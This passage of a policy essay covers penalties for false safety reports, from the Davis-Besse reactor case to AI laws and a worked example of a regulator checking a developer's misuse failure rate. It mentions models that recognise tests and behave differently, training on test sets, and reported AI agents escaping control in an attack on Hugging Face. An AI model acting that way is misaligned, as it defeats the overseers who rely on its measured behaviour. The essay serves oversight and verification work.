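| Staff inspected the lid in 1996, found no leakage and cleaned it | They had not inspected every nozzle in 1996, and old deposits were still there in 1998 |

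Some of these answers are more evasive than false. The October letter, for example, stated that the 1998 and 2000 inspections found no leakage in the areas "that could be inspected". A careful reader might have asked how large those areas were. The letter also said that staff had recently rewatched the inspection videos, so the NRC knew the videos existed.

The NRC relied partly on the letters when it allowed the plant to run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the end of 2001. Workers found the hole about three weeks after the shutdown, according to the NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). The agency believed it would have shut the plant down at once if it had known about the leak. Martin Virgilio, a senior NRC official, told reporters that the hole had posed a threat to the public, though he believed the plant's safety systems would have prevented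 a disaster if they had worked properly.

### What the indicators could have shown

Davis-Besse was not known as a bad plant, and the NRC used it as an example of average performance when trying out its first indicators.

The coolant leak indicator was the one most likely to give a warning, but it was poorly suited to this fault. In July 2001 the plant's staff recorded leakage from unknown sources of 0.125 to 0.145 gallons (about half a litre) a minute. The legal limit for such leakage was 1 gallon a minute. The NRC bases the indicator's thresholds on legal limits of this kind, so a leak at about one-seventh of the limit was unlikely to change the indicator's colour.

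The danger depended on where the water was coming from. The plant's licence allowed small leaks from seals and unknown sources, but none through the wall of the reactor vessel or its nozzles. An indicator that measures only the volume of leakage would give the same figure whether half a litre a minute came from a worn seal or a cracked nozzle. Other indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, had even less connection with corrosion of the lid. The plant could therefore have reported every figure correctly while the hole in the lid grew.

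The rising trend and the clogged filters were more informative than the level, but neither was an indicator. The NRC accepted that its figures would give little or no warning of some serious events, and it relied on inspectors to cover the gaps. But in this case, the NRC's staff relied on letters about inspections that the company had carried out itself.

### Fines, a ban and criminal trials

The NRC rated the failure red, its most serious rating, in May 2003. Its investigators then referred the case to the Department of Justice, and in April 2005 the agency proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest up to then.

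| Violation | Grade | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor from May 2000 to February 2002 with a leak through the vessel's nozzles | Red finding | $5,000,000 |
| False records of the cleaning and inspection in 2000 | Level I, wilful | $110,000 |
| Closing internal reports about the deposits without finding their cause | Level II, wilful | $110,000 |
| Failing to follow the plant's own cleaning and inspection procedure | Level II, wilful | $110,000 |
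| False and incomplete answers to the NRC in 2001 | Level I, wilful | $120,000 |

The fines for the four wilful violations came to $450,000, which the NRC's *Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2005) describes as the legal maximum. Only two of the four concerned misleading records and letters, and the company paid $230,000 for those, about 4 percent of the total penalty. The formula would have given $176,000 for each level II violation and $220,000 or $240,000 for each level I violation, but the cap cut them all to nearly the same amount.

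The $120,000 fine for the false answers looks especially small compared with what the company stood to gain. The answers helped it avoid a separate shutdown for the inspection. A reactor of about 900 megawatts, roughly the size of Davis-Besse, sells $27,000 of electricity an hour at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, so the fine equaled the revenue from less than five hours of output.

The NRC calculated that it could have fined FirstEnergy about $75 million for the leak alone by charging the daily maximum for the whole period. It asked for $5 million because it aims to deter violations more than to punish them, and because the long shutdown had already cost the company a great deal. FirstEnergy paid in full. It admitted that the cleaning records were misleading, but declined to address whether anyone had acted wilfully.

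In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid criminal prosecution over the letters, more than 230 times what the NRC had fined it for them. More than $23 million of this was fines, and $4.3 million was for community projects such as restoring wetlands. The company accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC, and it promised not to pass the cost on to its customers.

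The government also pursued individuals. Under the rule on deliberate misconduct, the NRC banned Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the cleaning in 2000, from nuclear work for five years. Prosecutors then charged Siemaszko, another former employee, David Geisen, and a former contractor, Rodney Cook, with misleading the NRC. Each faced up to five years in prison. A fourth man, the design engineer Prasoon Goyal, made a deal to defer prosecution.

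In 2007 a jury convicted Geisen on some counts and acquitted Cook. Another jury convicted Siemaszko on some counts in 2008. Both convicted men received probation. Several people had worked on the letters, which made it hard to prove what each of them knew. The NRC's accuracy rule avoids that problem because it holds the company responsible for a wrong statement, whoever wrote it.

### An analysis for the insurers

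Eleven months after the $28 million agreement, FirstEnergy failed to tell the NRC promptly about another document. In December 2006, during a dispute with its insurer over the damage, it submitted an expert analysis by the consulting firm Exponent. The company's own investigation had found that the nozzle leaked for more than four years, but Exponent concluded that the hole might have formed as little as four months after substantial leakage began.

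If a hole can form in four months, that matters for safety at other plants too, because reactors commonly run for a year and a half or more between refuelling shutdowns. The NRC learned of the analysis only in February 2007, after the insurer had written to the company. The agency found no immediate safety concern but wanted to know which explanation FirstEnergy believed.

In May the company told the NRC that Exponent's timeline was more accurate than its own, but admitted that it hadn't evaluated all of Exponent's assumptions. In June, after a formal demand for information, it stood by its original investigation as the best basis for preventing another such event. The company was favouring one account for its insurer and another for its regulator, which made both hard to trust.

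The NRC's *In the Matter of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company* (2007), an order that the company accepted in August, imposed no fine. It required training for selected staff, including some in the parent company, and two reviews by outside consultants. FirstEnergy also had to set up a formal process for checking whether reports written for commercial purposes had implications for safety. That was a sensible remedy, because licensees must notify the NRC only of information whose significance they have recognised, and the new process required FirstEnergy to check for that significance.

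### A list of medicines

In the other case, a reactor operator at Davis-Besse signed forms listing his prescription medicines when he knew the list was wrong. The company used the list in medical forms that it sent to the NRC, so the company itself broke the accuracy rule. According to the NRC's *In the Matter of All Power Reactor Licensees* (2016), the false information was material because the operator's medical qualification depended on it.

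The two sides settled through a mediator in July 2016, after an investigation that took almost a year. The NRC agreed not to issue a violation. The company agreed to retrain staff at all its plants, publish an article about the case in the trade press and change its medical procedures. The new procedures let the doctor ask an operator for pharmacy receipts or purchase records.

The receipts are probably the most useful part of the settlement. Training reminds people that they have to tell the truth, but receipts let the doctor check what the operator says against a pharmacy's record.

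### What enforcement achieved

The accuracy rule did not uncover the false statements at Davis-Besse. Investigators found them in FirstEnergy's letters and records after workers discovered the hole in the lid. The NRC's yearly checks of reported indicators wouldn't have found them either, because the statements concerned inspections and cleaning rather than those indicators. If the lid had lasted a few more years, the false statements might have remained undetected.

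Evidence contradicting the letters already existed in 2001. An NRC inspector who had asked for the video from the 2000 shutdown could have compared it with the September letter in a day or so. This would have cost far less than the investigation that followed, and it might have stopped the reactor before the end of the year. Before granting a delay based on a company's report, a regulator should ask for the records behind it. For an AI developer that wants permission to release a model, those records would be the stored answers and the list of test runs.

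Enforcement did more after the hole was discovered. Before the plant could restart, FirstEnergy had to check whether its other statements to the NRC were accurate. It first checked about 20 percent of its submissions from January 1996 to March 2002. Several contained information that might have been incomplete or inaccurate, so it enlarged the sample. Without pressure from the NRC, the company would have had little reason to look for more of its own errors.

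It is harder to tell whether the penalties made the rest of the industry more honest. The few indicator errors that inspectors found in later years can't settle the question, and neither can totals of enforcement actions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 of the more serious actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, but these totals cover violations of every kind and leave out any lies that went undetected.

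FirstEnergy's later record is only modest evidence that penalties deter. The company was slow to share the Exponent analysis within a year of paying the largest penalty ever imposed on a nuclear operator, although this was a less serious failure than the letters of 2001. The medical case is little evidence about the company's management, because the individual operator had deceived the company too.

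The shutdown probably cost the company more than the fines did. Davis-Besse stayed shut for more than two years while the company replaced the lid and improved other safety systems. At the same assumed price of electricity, the plant would have sold more than $400 million of power in that time, over ten times the $33 million in penalties. That loss gave other operators good reason to inspect their own reactors more carefully, regardless of the NRC's fines.

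That cost fell on FirstEnergy because the damage was to its own reactor and somebody eventually found it. An AI developer that understates its rate of dangerous answers may never face a similar cost, because its product would keep working and earning money. Legal penalties would have to provide much more of the deterrent than they did at Davis-Besse.

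## Penalties for false safety reports by AI developers

How heavy a penalty has to be depends on how often the regulator catches a false report. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). For a company that cares only about money, lying doesn't pay if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from lying

Suppose a developer's model gives dangerous answers to 6 percent of test requests. Admitting this would delay the launch and cost $50 million, so the developer considers reporting 2 percent.

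| Penalty | Chance of being caught that would deter the lie |
|---|---|
| $1 million | None is high enough |
| $10 million | None is high enough |
| $100 million | Above 50% |
| $600 million (3 percent of $20 billion in yearly turnover) | Above 8.3% |

With a $1 million fine, the developer would come out $49 million ahead even if the regulator caught every lie.

A lie counts as "caught" here only if the regulator finds the false figure, proves its case and collects the fine. A regulator that found one false figure in five and could prove half of those cases would catch only 10 percent of lies. The fine in the last row is a maximum. If the regulator usually imposed a tenth of it, $60 million, it would need to catch 83 percent of lies.

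A developer may also lose customers if its lie is exposed. If exposure costs it $400 million in business, even a $1 million fine deters the lie once the chance of being caught exceeds about 12.5 percent. The risk of being exposed by an investigation would then be a far stronger deterrent than the fine. But customers have little reason to leave over a false figure about biological weapons, so a regulator shouldn't rely on lost business to deter lying.

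### Discounts for companies that confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how a regulator can reward companies for reporting their own violations without weakening deterrence. The regulator sets the penalty for a self-reported violation slightly below what the company could expect to pay, on average, if it kept quiet.

With a $600 million fine and a 10 percent chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $60 million. The regulator could charge $55 million to a developer that confesses. Lying would still lose the developer money, because it gains $50 million from the lie, but a developer that has already lied does better to confess. The regulator also saves the cost of an investigation. If it waived the fine, developers could lie, confess and keep the $50 million.

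The EPA tried something similar in 1991 with chemical companies that had failed to hand over studies suggesting their products were dangerous. It offered fixed penalties of $6,000 or $15,000 per study, capped at $1 million per company, and received more than 10,000 submissions. That is a good result if a regulator mainly wants the information, but it also shows how much companies had withheld.

A discount on the fine for confessing works less well when publicity costs the developer more than the fine. If the developer would lose $400 million in business whether it confessed or was caught, keeping quiet would cost it $100 million on average (10 percent of $1 billion), while confessing would cost at least $400 million. A regulator can reduce this problem by making corrections routine, as they are for reactor indicators, so that each one attracts little attention.

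### What the three main laws forbid

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses almost the same words. The European Commission's *Article 101* penalises incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests.

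| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Mental state required | None stated | None stated | Intent or negligence |
| Good-faith defence | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | The same | None in the fining rule, but a careful mistake isn't negligent |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
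| Who enforces it | The Attorney General only | The Attorney General | The European Commission |

Under the American laws, honesty alone is not a defence. A developer that sincerely believed its 2 percent figure but never had anyone check the marking might fail the test of reasonableness. The word "misleading" could also cover a developer that publishes the best of 27 genuine results without mentioning the other 26. Courts will have to decide how broadly to interpret the word.

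An earlier version of New York's law banned only statements that a developer *knowingly* made false or misleading, according to the National Law Review. The state would have had to prove what people at the company knew, as prosecutors struggled to do after Davis-Besse. The final version is easier to enforce in that respect, but legislators cut the fines sharply from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster notes. California's legislature also cut the fine in its bill from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Neither a $10 million fine nor a $1 million fine would deter a lie worth $50 million to the developer. For a lie worth $5 million, a $10 million fine would work if the state caught more than half of all lies, but a $1 million fine never would.

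California's SB 53 prohibits any company that trains a frontier model from lying about catastrophic risk, but it sets fines only for large developers.

The EU's maximum is the only one of the three that grows with the company. Its rule on misleading answers has a different gap, because it covers what a developer tells the Commission on request and doesn't mention what it publishes. The AI Office can deal with that by formally asking a developer to confirm the figures in its system card. (A separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, covers misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products.)

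### Enforcement and alleged breaches

California doesn't appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but the first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

The case is partly about safety claims. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. OpenAI has since told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

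OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the state. Bonta disputes that it cooperated. His office served a subpoena in September, and OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to the complaint. The state has not yet proved any of its allegations in court.

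The older laws may be more useful. SB 53 provides only for a fine, while Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Small fines can add up if a court counts each misled customer as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. At $2,500 each, 20,000 violations would cancel out a gain of $50 million.

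Giving up profits is a weak deterrent because a developer that lies keeps its $50 million unless it is caught, and returning the money only puts it back where it started. If the only added penalty were a $1 million fine, the state would have to catch 98 percent of lies to make lying unprofitable.

The clearest allegations under SB 53 come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, which claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety commitments (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said its framework's wording was ambiguous.

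In September the Midas Project alleged at least three more breaches. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI assessed the models under an older framework that doesn't cover loss of control. The company said that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet the legal requirements.

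Anyone can check whether a system card contains a risk tier, so these allegations should be much easier to settle than a claim that a published tier is wrong. If a court upheld the allegations about all three releases and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI could pay at most $3 million.

### Two cases about stated error rates

American authorities have already challenged AI companies' figures under general consumer law. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate", meaning how often the software made up something serious, of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate.

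A rate that low is very hard to establish. Even if a company found no severe errors, it would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95 percent confident that its true rate was no higher. At two minutes per summary, that would take 10,000 hours.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine in the settlement, which was announced in September 2024. If it advertises such a figure again, it must either explain what the figure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to check the product's performance. These terms are sensible for any safety indicator and would have exposed many of the choices of method that make AI figures hard to compare.

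The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, had stronger evidence against Workado. The company advertised that its tool could tell AI-written from human-written text with 98 percent accuracy. Independent testing found that it was 53 percent accurate on ordinary text, where guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, so the problem was mostly that customers used it on other text.

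The FTC's order became final in August 2025. It requires Workado to have reliable evidence for future accuracy claims, keep that evidence and notify its customers. Workado paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim of this kind. If it breaks the order, it could be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

Both authorities corrected the claims but imposed no financial penalty on the companies. In Becker's terms, the penalty for a first offence was close to zero, apart from legal costs and embarrassment.

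### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so its investors now have a financial interest in whether its statements are true. US law bans material falsehoods in connection with the sale of shares. The ban already applied to private share sales, but a listed company has many more shareholders who can sue, and it must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

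Investors who sue over a false public statement usually have to show that the company lied or was reckless. They don't have to show either if the statement is in the document with which the company first offers its shares. A false safety figure in that document could therefore cost a developer a lot of money, even if it was an honest mistake.

A developer that lies about safety can owe its shareholders far more than it would owe in penalties under the AI laws. If a company worth $1 trillion loses 1 percent of its value when a lie comes out, its shareholders lose $10 billion. They usually recover only a small part of such losses, but even 1 percent of $10 billion would be $100 million.

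The SEC has applied these rules to claims about AI. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation, which sold voice ordering systems to drive-through restaurants, had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated the need for human order-takers. Most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto had cooperated and was short of money.

Securities law protects investors, however, and their interests can differ from the public's. A false figure violates that law only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it. Investors would probably care about a 6 percent rate of dangerous answers if it delayed a launch, but might not care if it only made a rare disaster slightly more likely. A stock market listing can also make lying more tempting, because executives who own shares gain when good news raises the share price.

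### Employees who know the figure is wrong

Every penalty above depends on somebody finding the lie, and the people most likely to know about it work for the developer. Suppose five employees know the true figure is 6 percent, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). At that chance, a $600 million fine would be more than enough to deter the $50 million lie. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and many own shares that would lose value, so the real chance may be lower.

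*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies and found that employees had exposed 17 percent of them. In healthcare, where people who report fraud against the government can receive part of the money recovered, the share was 41 percent. This suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although healthcare differs from other industries in many ways.

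SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has broken the law. A tester who has good reason to believe that a published figure violates SB 53 doesn't also have to show that it puts anyone in danger. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

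*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. Legislators removed contractors, for example, whom a developer may well use to mark its test answers. Employees not covered by SB 53's protections can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas the SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in larger cases.

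New York's amended law has no section on employees, though the National Law Review described a ban on retaliation in the earlier version. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act.

### Whether penalties make companies measure less

A developer can avoid making a false statement by saying nothing. Suppose a new test has a 10 percent chance of revealing a problem that would cost $100 million to fix or disclose. Running the test would cost the developer $10 million on average, plus the price of the test itself. If the law punishes reporting false results but doesn't require the test, a higher fine won't encourage the developer to run it and may discourage it from doing so.

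Developers can also avoid penalties by making vaguer claims. Pieces must explain its figures only if it advertises them, so it could call its product "highly accurate" instead. American courts often dismiss investors' complaints about general statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. SB 53 makes developers' own frameworks binding, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

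The objection is sound in theory, but there is little direct evidence of the problem among AI developers. xAI removed two numerical limits from its framework in 2026 for unknown reasons. OpenAI kept publishing detailed results under its older framework but left out the new tiers. The fines in SB 53 are so small that they probably explain neither decision. The problem would be more likely to appear if a legislature raised them.

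The most direct answer is to require particular tests and to penalise a missing result at least as heavily as a false one. Neither California nor New York requires particular tests. The regulator would have to keep its list of tests up to date, and developers would still have little reason to look for dangers the list doesn't cover. To encourage them to look, the law could protect a developer that runs an extra test, promptly reports a bad result and deals with the danger.

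A regulator can also discourage lying by reducing what a developer loses when it reports a bad figure, since avoiding that loss is the gain from lying. If the regulator responds to a 6 percent rate by requiring better filters that cost $10 million, instead of a delay that costs $50 million, a $600 million fine needs only a 1.7 percent chance of detection to deter lying. The regulator should therefore impose heavy fines for false reports and respond to bad results with more scrutiny and required repairs. Some results will be bad enough to justify stopping a launch whatever it costs, and for those the regulator has to rely on checking the figure.

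The good-faith defence protects developers that make honest mistakes, but it could also reward those that keep poor records. SB 53 requires developers to keep information for five years only if they have redacted it from a published document. A better rule would let developers claim good faith only if they had kept the test logs and the tested model.

An April 2024 draft bill in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, as Pho recounts, and SB 53 has no equivalent. Chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies already have to certify quarterly and annual reports, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones, but that requirement doesn't cover system cards. The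 Florida Attorney General is trying to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable under consumer law, which is a much less certain way to penalize an individual.

An executive who has to sign a safety report is personally liable if it is false, and can't pass that risk on to shareholders. A $1 million penalty is serious for most employees but trivial for a company with $20 billion in turnover. However, because prosecutors have to prove what the executives knew, executives may avoid learning about problems before they sign.

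The wording of the statement can make it harder for an executive to sign without asking about the tests. The executive could state how many times the company ran the test, which version of the model it tested, who checked the marking and that the report includes every run, instead of certifying that the report is "accurate to the best of my knowledge". An executive who signed without asking would be making specific claims without any basis, and an inspector could check each one against the logs.

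## A worked check of one reported figure

In this invented example, a developer reports that 0.4 percent of severe-misuse test requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent, get past its model's safeguards. It sent 2,000 requests and counted eight failures. A rate above 1 percent would bring closer scrutiny.

When the report arrives, the regulator checks that it gives the number of requests and runs, the test setup and a fingerprint of the model. Eight failures in 2,000 give a 95 percent interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 percent, so the developer's failure rate is below the threshold if its count is right. A smaller test might not have shown that. Anthropic uses 300 harmful requests to test for election-related misuse, and even no failures would only rule out rates above about 1 percent.

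The regulator then opens ordinary accounts and sends the public model 500 fresh requests, one attempt each. It gets nine usable answers, or 1.8 percent.

### What nine failures prove

At a true rate of 0.4 percent, the regulator should expect two failures in 500. The chance of nine or more is

1 − Σ C(500, *k*) × 0.004ᵏ × 0.996⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0002, summing over *k* from 0 to 8

or about twice in 10,000 trials. The developer may also have been lucky in its own test. Allowing for that, a gap this large would still arise only about once in 400 times.

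The 95 percent interval around the regulator's result runs from roughly 0.8 to 3.4 percent. It excludes the reported rate of 0.4 percent, so the result contradicts the report. But the interval includes the 1 percent threshold, and a model with a true rate of exactly 1 percent would fail nine or more times in about 7 percent of such tests, so the result doesn't prove that the developer crossed the threshold.

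These calculations assume 500 separate requests. In one test of its coding agent, Anthropic runs 61 malicious requests ten times each, and those 610 answers provide less information than answers to 610 different requests would. If the regulator's nine failures all came from rewordings of two scenarios, its interval would be much too narrow.

If the true rate is 1.8 percent, the number of requests that gives an 80 percent chance of an interval entirely above 1 percent is approximately

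*n* ≈ [(1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.018 × 0.982)) ÷ 0.008]² ≈ 1,470

An exact calculation puts the number of new requests needed nearer 1,600. With that many, 25 or more failures would show that the rate is above the threshold, and eight or fewer that it is below. Nine to 24 failures would be inconclusive. An honest developer with a true rate of 0.4 percent would have about an 80 percent chance of being cleared. But if the true rate were 1.2 percent, the regulator would need about 20,500 requests, which would take one specialist more than 680 hours to mark at two minutes each.

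The regulator should choose the number of requests in advance. If it keeps adding requests until the interval excludes 1 percent, it makes the same mistake as a developer that reruns a test until it passes. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval that stays valid however often someone checks it.

### Checking the regulator's own work

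Before telling the developer about the nine failures, the regulator orders it to keep the tested model, its settings and all the logs. The regulator then looks for its own mistakes, starting with the marking.

An automated grader could produce the whole gap. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relationship, which for a single attempt per request is

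measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

where *t* is the share of real failures that the grader catches and *f* is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. If *t* is 90 percent and *f* is 1.5 percent, a model with a true rate of 0.4 percent scores about 1.85 percent.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by converting the threshold in the same way. Here the 1 percent threshold would become about 2.4 percent, and the regulator's result would be below it. The paper also allows for uncertainty in *t* and *f*, which people have to estimate by marking some answers themselves. Estimating them is a serious problem at low rates. To estimate *f* to within 0.3 percentage points, people would have to mark about 6,300 harmless answers, so it is cheaper to have a specialist mark all 500 answers.

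The regulator can't use values of *t* and *f* from tests of another model either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a grader is right 80 percent of the time on each of two equally unsafe models, yet scores one at 46 percent and the other at 60 percent.

A second specialist should check that the nine requests ask for severe misuse. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published set of "harmful" requests included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes 11 possible breaches that outside testers reported. Anthropic decided that its policy permitted one of them, and in the other ten the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each allowed.

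The regulator also has to know which model answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one outside test, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of tasks and handed them to an older model, and only a separate log recorded the switch. A failure by the older model would still matter to the public, but it would be weak evidence about whether the reported figure is accurate.

### Five explanations and how to separate them

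The costs below are rough estimates that assume specialists are paid $100 an hour and take two minutes to mark an answer. They also assume 2,000 tokens per answer at $50 per million, the price that *Behold Mythos!* gives for Fable 5. Each answer then costs 10 cents to generate and $3.33 to mark. The table lists the checks in the order the regulator should make them.

| Explanation | Innocent or culpable | Next check | Result that would support it | Likely cost |
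|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Usually innocent | Compare fingerprints, then send the 500 fresh requests to the stored version | About two failures instead of nine | $2,500 |
| Favourable setup | Either | Send the developer's 2,000 requests to the stored model, set up as in the regulator's test | About 36 failures instead of eight | $7,000 |
| Harder requests | Innocent | Send 500 requests from each set to two other companies' models | Those models also fail more often on the fresh requests | $7,000 |
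| Training on the test | Either | Make the same comparison, then search the training data for the test requests | Only this developer's model does worse on the fresh requests | $5,000 more |
| False entry | Culpable if someone knew | Re-mark the 2,000 stored answers, compare the list of runs with computing records and question staff | More than eight failures, or missing runs | $7,000 for marking, perhaps $50,000 with interviews |

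The regulator starts with the model because a change to it would confuse every later comparison. It can also check from outside whether the model has changed, if it has been monitoring the service since launch. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for short inputs on which a model is almost evenly divided between two first words. Even a tiny change to the model tends to tip it towards one of them. They checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which was confirmed by a provider's public change log. Hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per service per year.

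Such a method shows that something changed, but not what or why. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports that two providers, when asked about suspected changes, replied that they couldn't share details. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test requests and send them to the right model, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out. The regulator therefore needs the legal power to compare fingerprints on the developer's own machines.

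The test setup can easily account for a gap of this size. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33 percent of harmful requests in 16 policy areas when testers connected to it directly, and on 0.47 percent when it had the standing instructions it gets in the chat product, claude.ai. Many of those requests were much less serious than severe misuse, and Anthropic graded strictly, but the model was the same in both tests.

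Small changes to a test can also move a figure across a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic reported results equivalent to a 1.49 percent failure rate for the earlier Fable 5 on claude.ai. In September it gave 0.46 percent for the same model, and attributed such differences to "routine evaluation updates". The rate without the standing instructions stayed at 3.06 percent, so the change seems to have affected only the claude.ai result. A regulator with a 1 percent threshold would need to know what changed, because the two figures fall on opposite sides of it.

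Harder requests could have as large an effect. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to get past its safeguards against hacking. If the regulator's specialists wrote more cunning requests than the developer's did, both organizations' figures could be right. Testing other companies' models on both sets helps check this, because those models are unlikely to have been trained on this developer's private test. If they do equally well on both sets but this developer's model does better on the developer's own, the developer has probably trained it on that test, perhaps by accident.

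The regulator can't do most of this from outside. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because the results depended on internal test software. It also found that such practices were common across the industry.

The checker looks for a false entry last because that explanation takes the most work to prove, and one of the others may make the work unnecessary. The checker still has to order the logs kept before starting, in case someone is tempted to delete them.

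### The decision

In the invented case, both specialists confirm all nine failures. The fingerprints show that the regulator tested the same model and filters as the developer, but with different standing instructions. The developer tested its chat product, which gives the model several pages of instructions about refusing dangerous requests. The regulator connected directly to the model, as business customers do, so its tests ran without those instructions.

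The regulator skips the rest of the first check and sends the developer's 2,000 requests to the model without those instructions. It gets 34 failures, or 1.7 percent, with an interval of about 1.2 to 2.4 percent. The same requests produced eight failures before, so harder requests can't explain the increase. Training on the test isn't the main cause either, because the model fails about as often on these requests as on the fresh ones.

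This run has more than the 1,600 requests needed, so it also settles the threshold question. A low result would have been less conclusive, because the developer could have trained on its own requests.

Finally, the regulator has new graders re-mark the stored answers from the original test. The graders also find eight failures, and the computing records show no sign of missing runs, so the regulator has no evidence of a false entry. It has spent about $16,000.

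The regulator publishes both figures, 0.4 percent for the chat product and 1.7 percent for direct access, and places the developer under closer scrutiny. It also changes its counting rules so that every developer must report the worst result among the setups it sells. Whether the developer broke the law depends on how it worded its report. The statement was true if it gave 0.4 percent for "our chat product", but misleading if it gave that figure for "our customers", even though every recorded result was genuine.

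### What each countermeasure can catch

The fresh requests revealed the gap in this case, but finding its cause took fingerprints and a second test. The table compares how the main countermeasures address the four ways a figure can mislead.

| Countermeasure | Honest error | Favourable method | Different behaviour in tests | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification inspection | Strong | Weak, unless the rules specify the method | Weak | Strong if the true records survive |
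| Auditor access to the model, records and staff | Strong | Strong | Partial, since the model may recognise the auditor's tests too | Strong if staff talk |
| Fingerprints and signed logs | Partial, catches the wrong version | Partial, exposes unreported runs if developers must log them all | Weak | Strong against later changes, weak against entries that were false from the start |
| Fresh secret questions | Partial, shows a gap but not its cause | Strong if the regulator chooses the setup | Strong against memorised questions, weak against a model that recognises tests | Partial, shows a gap but not its cause |
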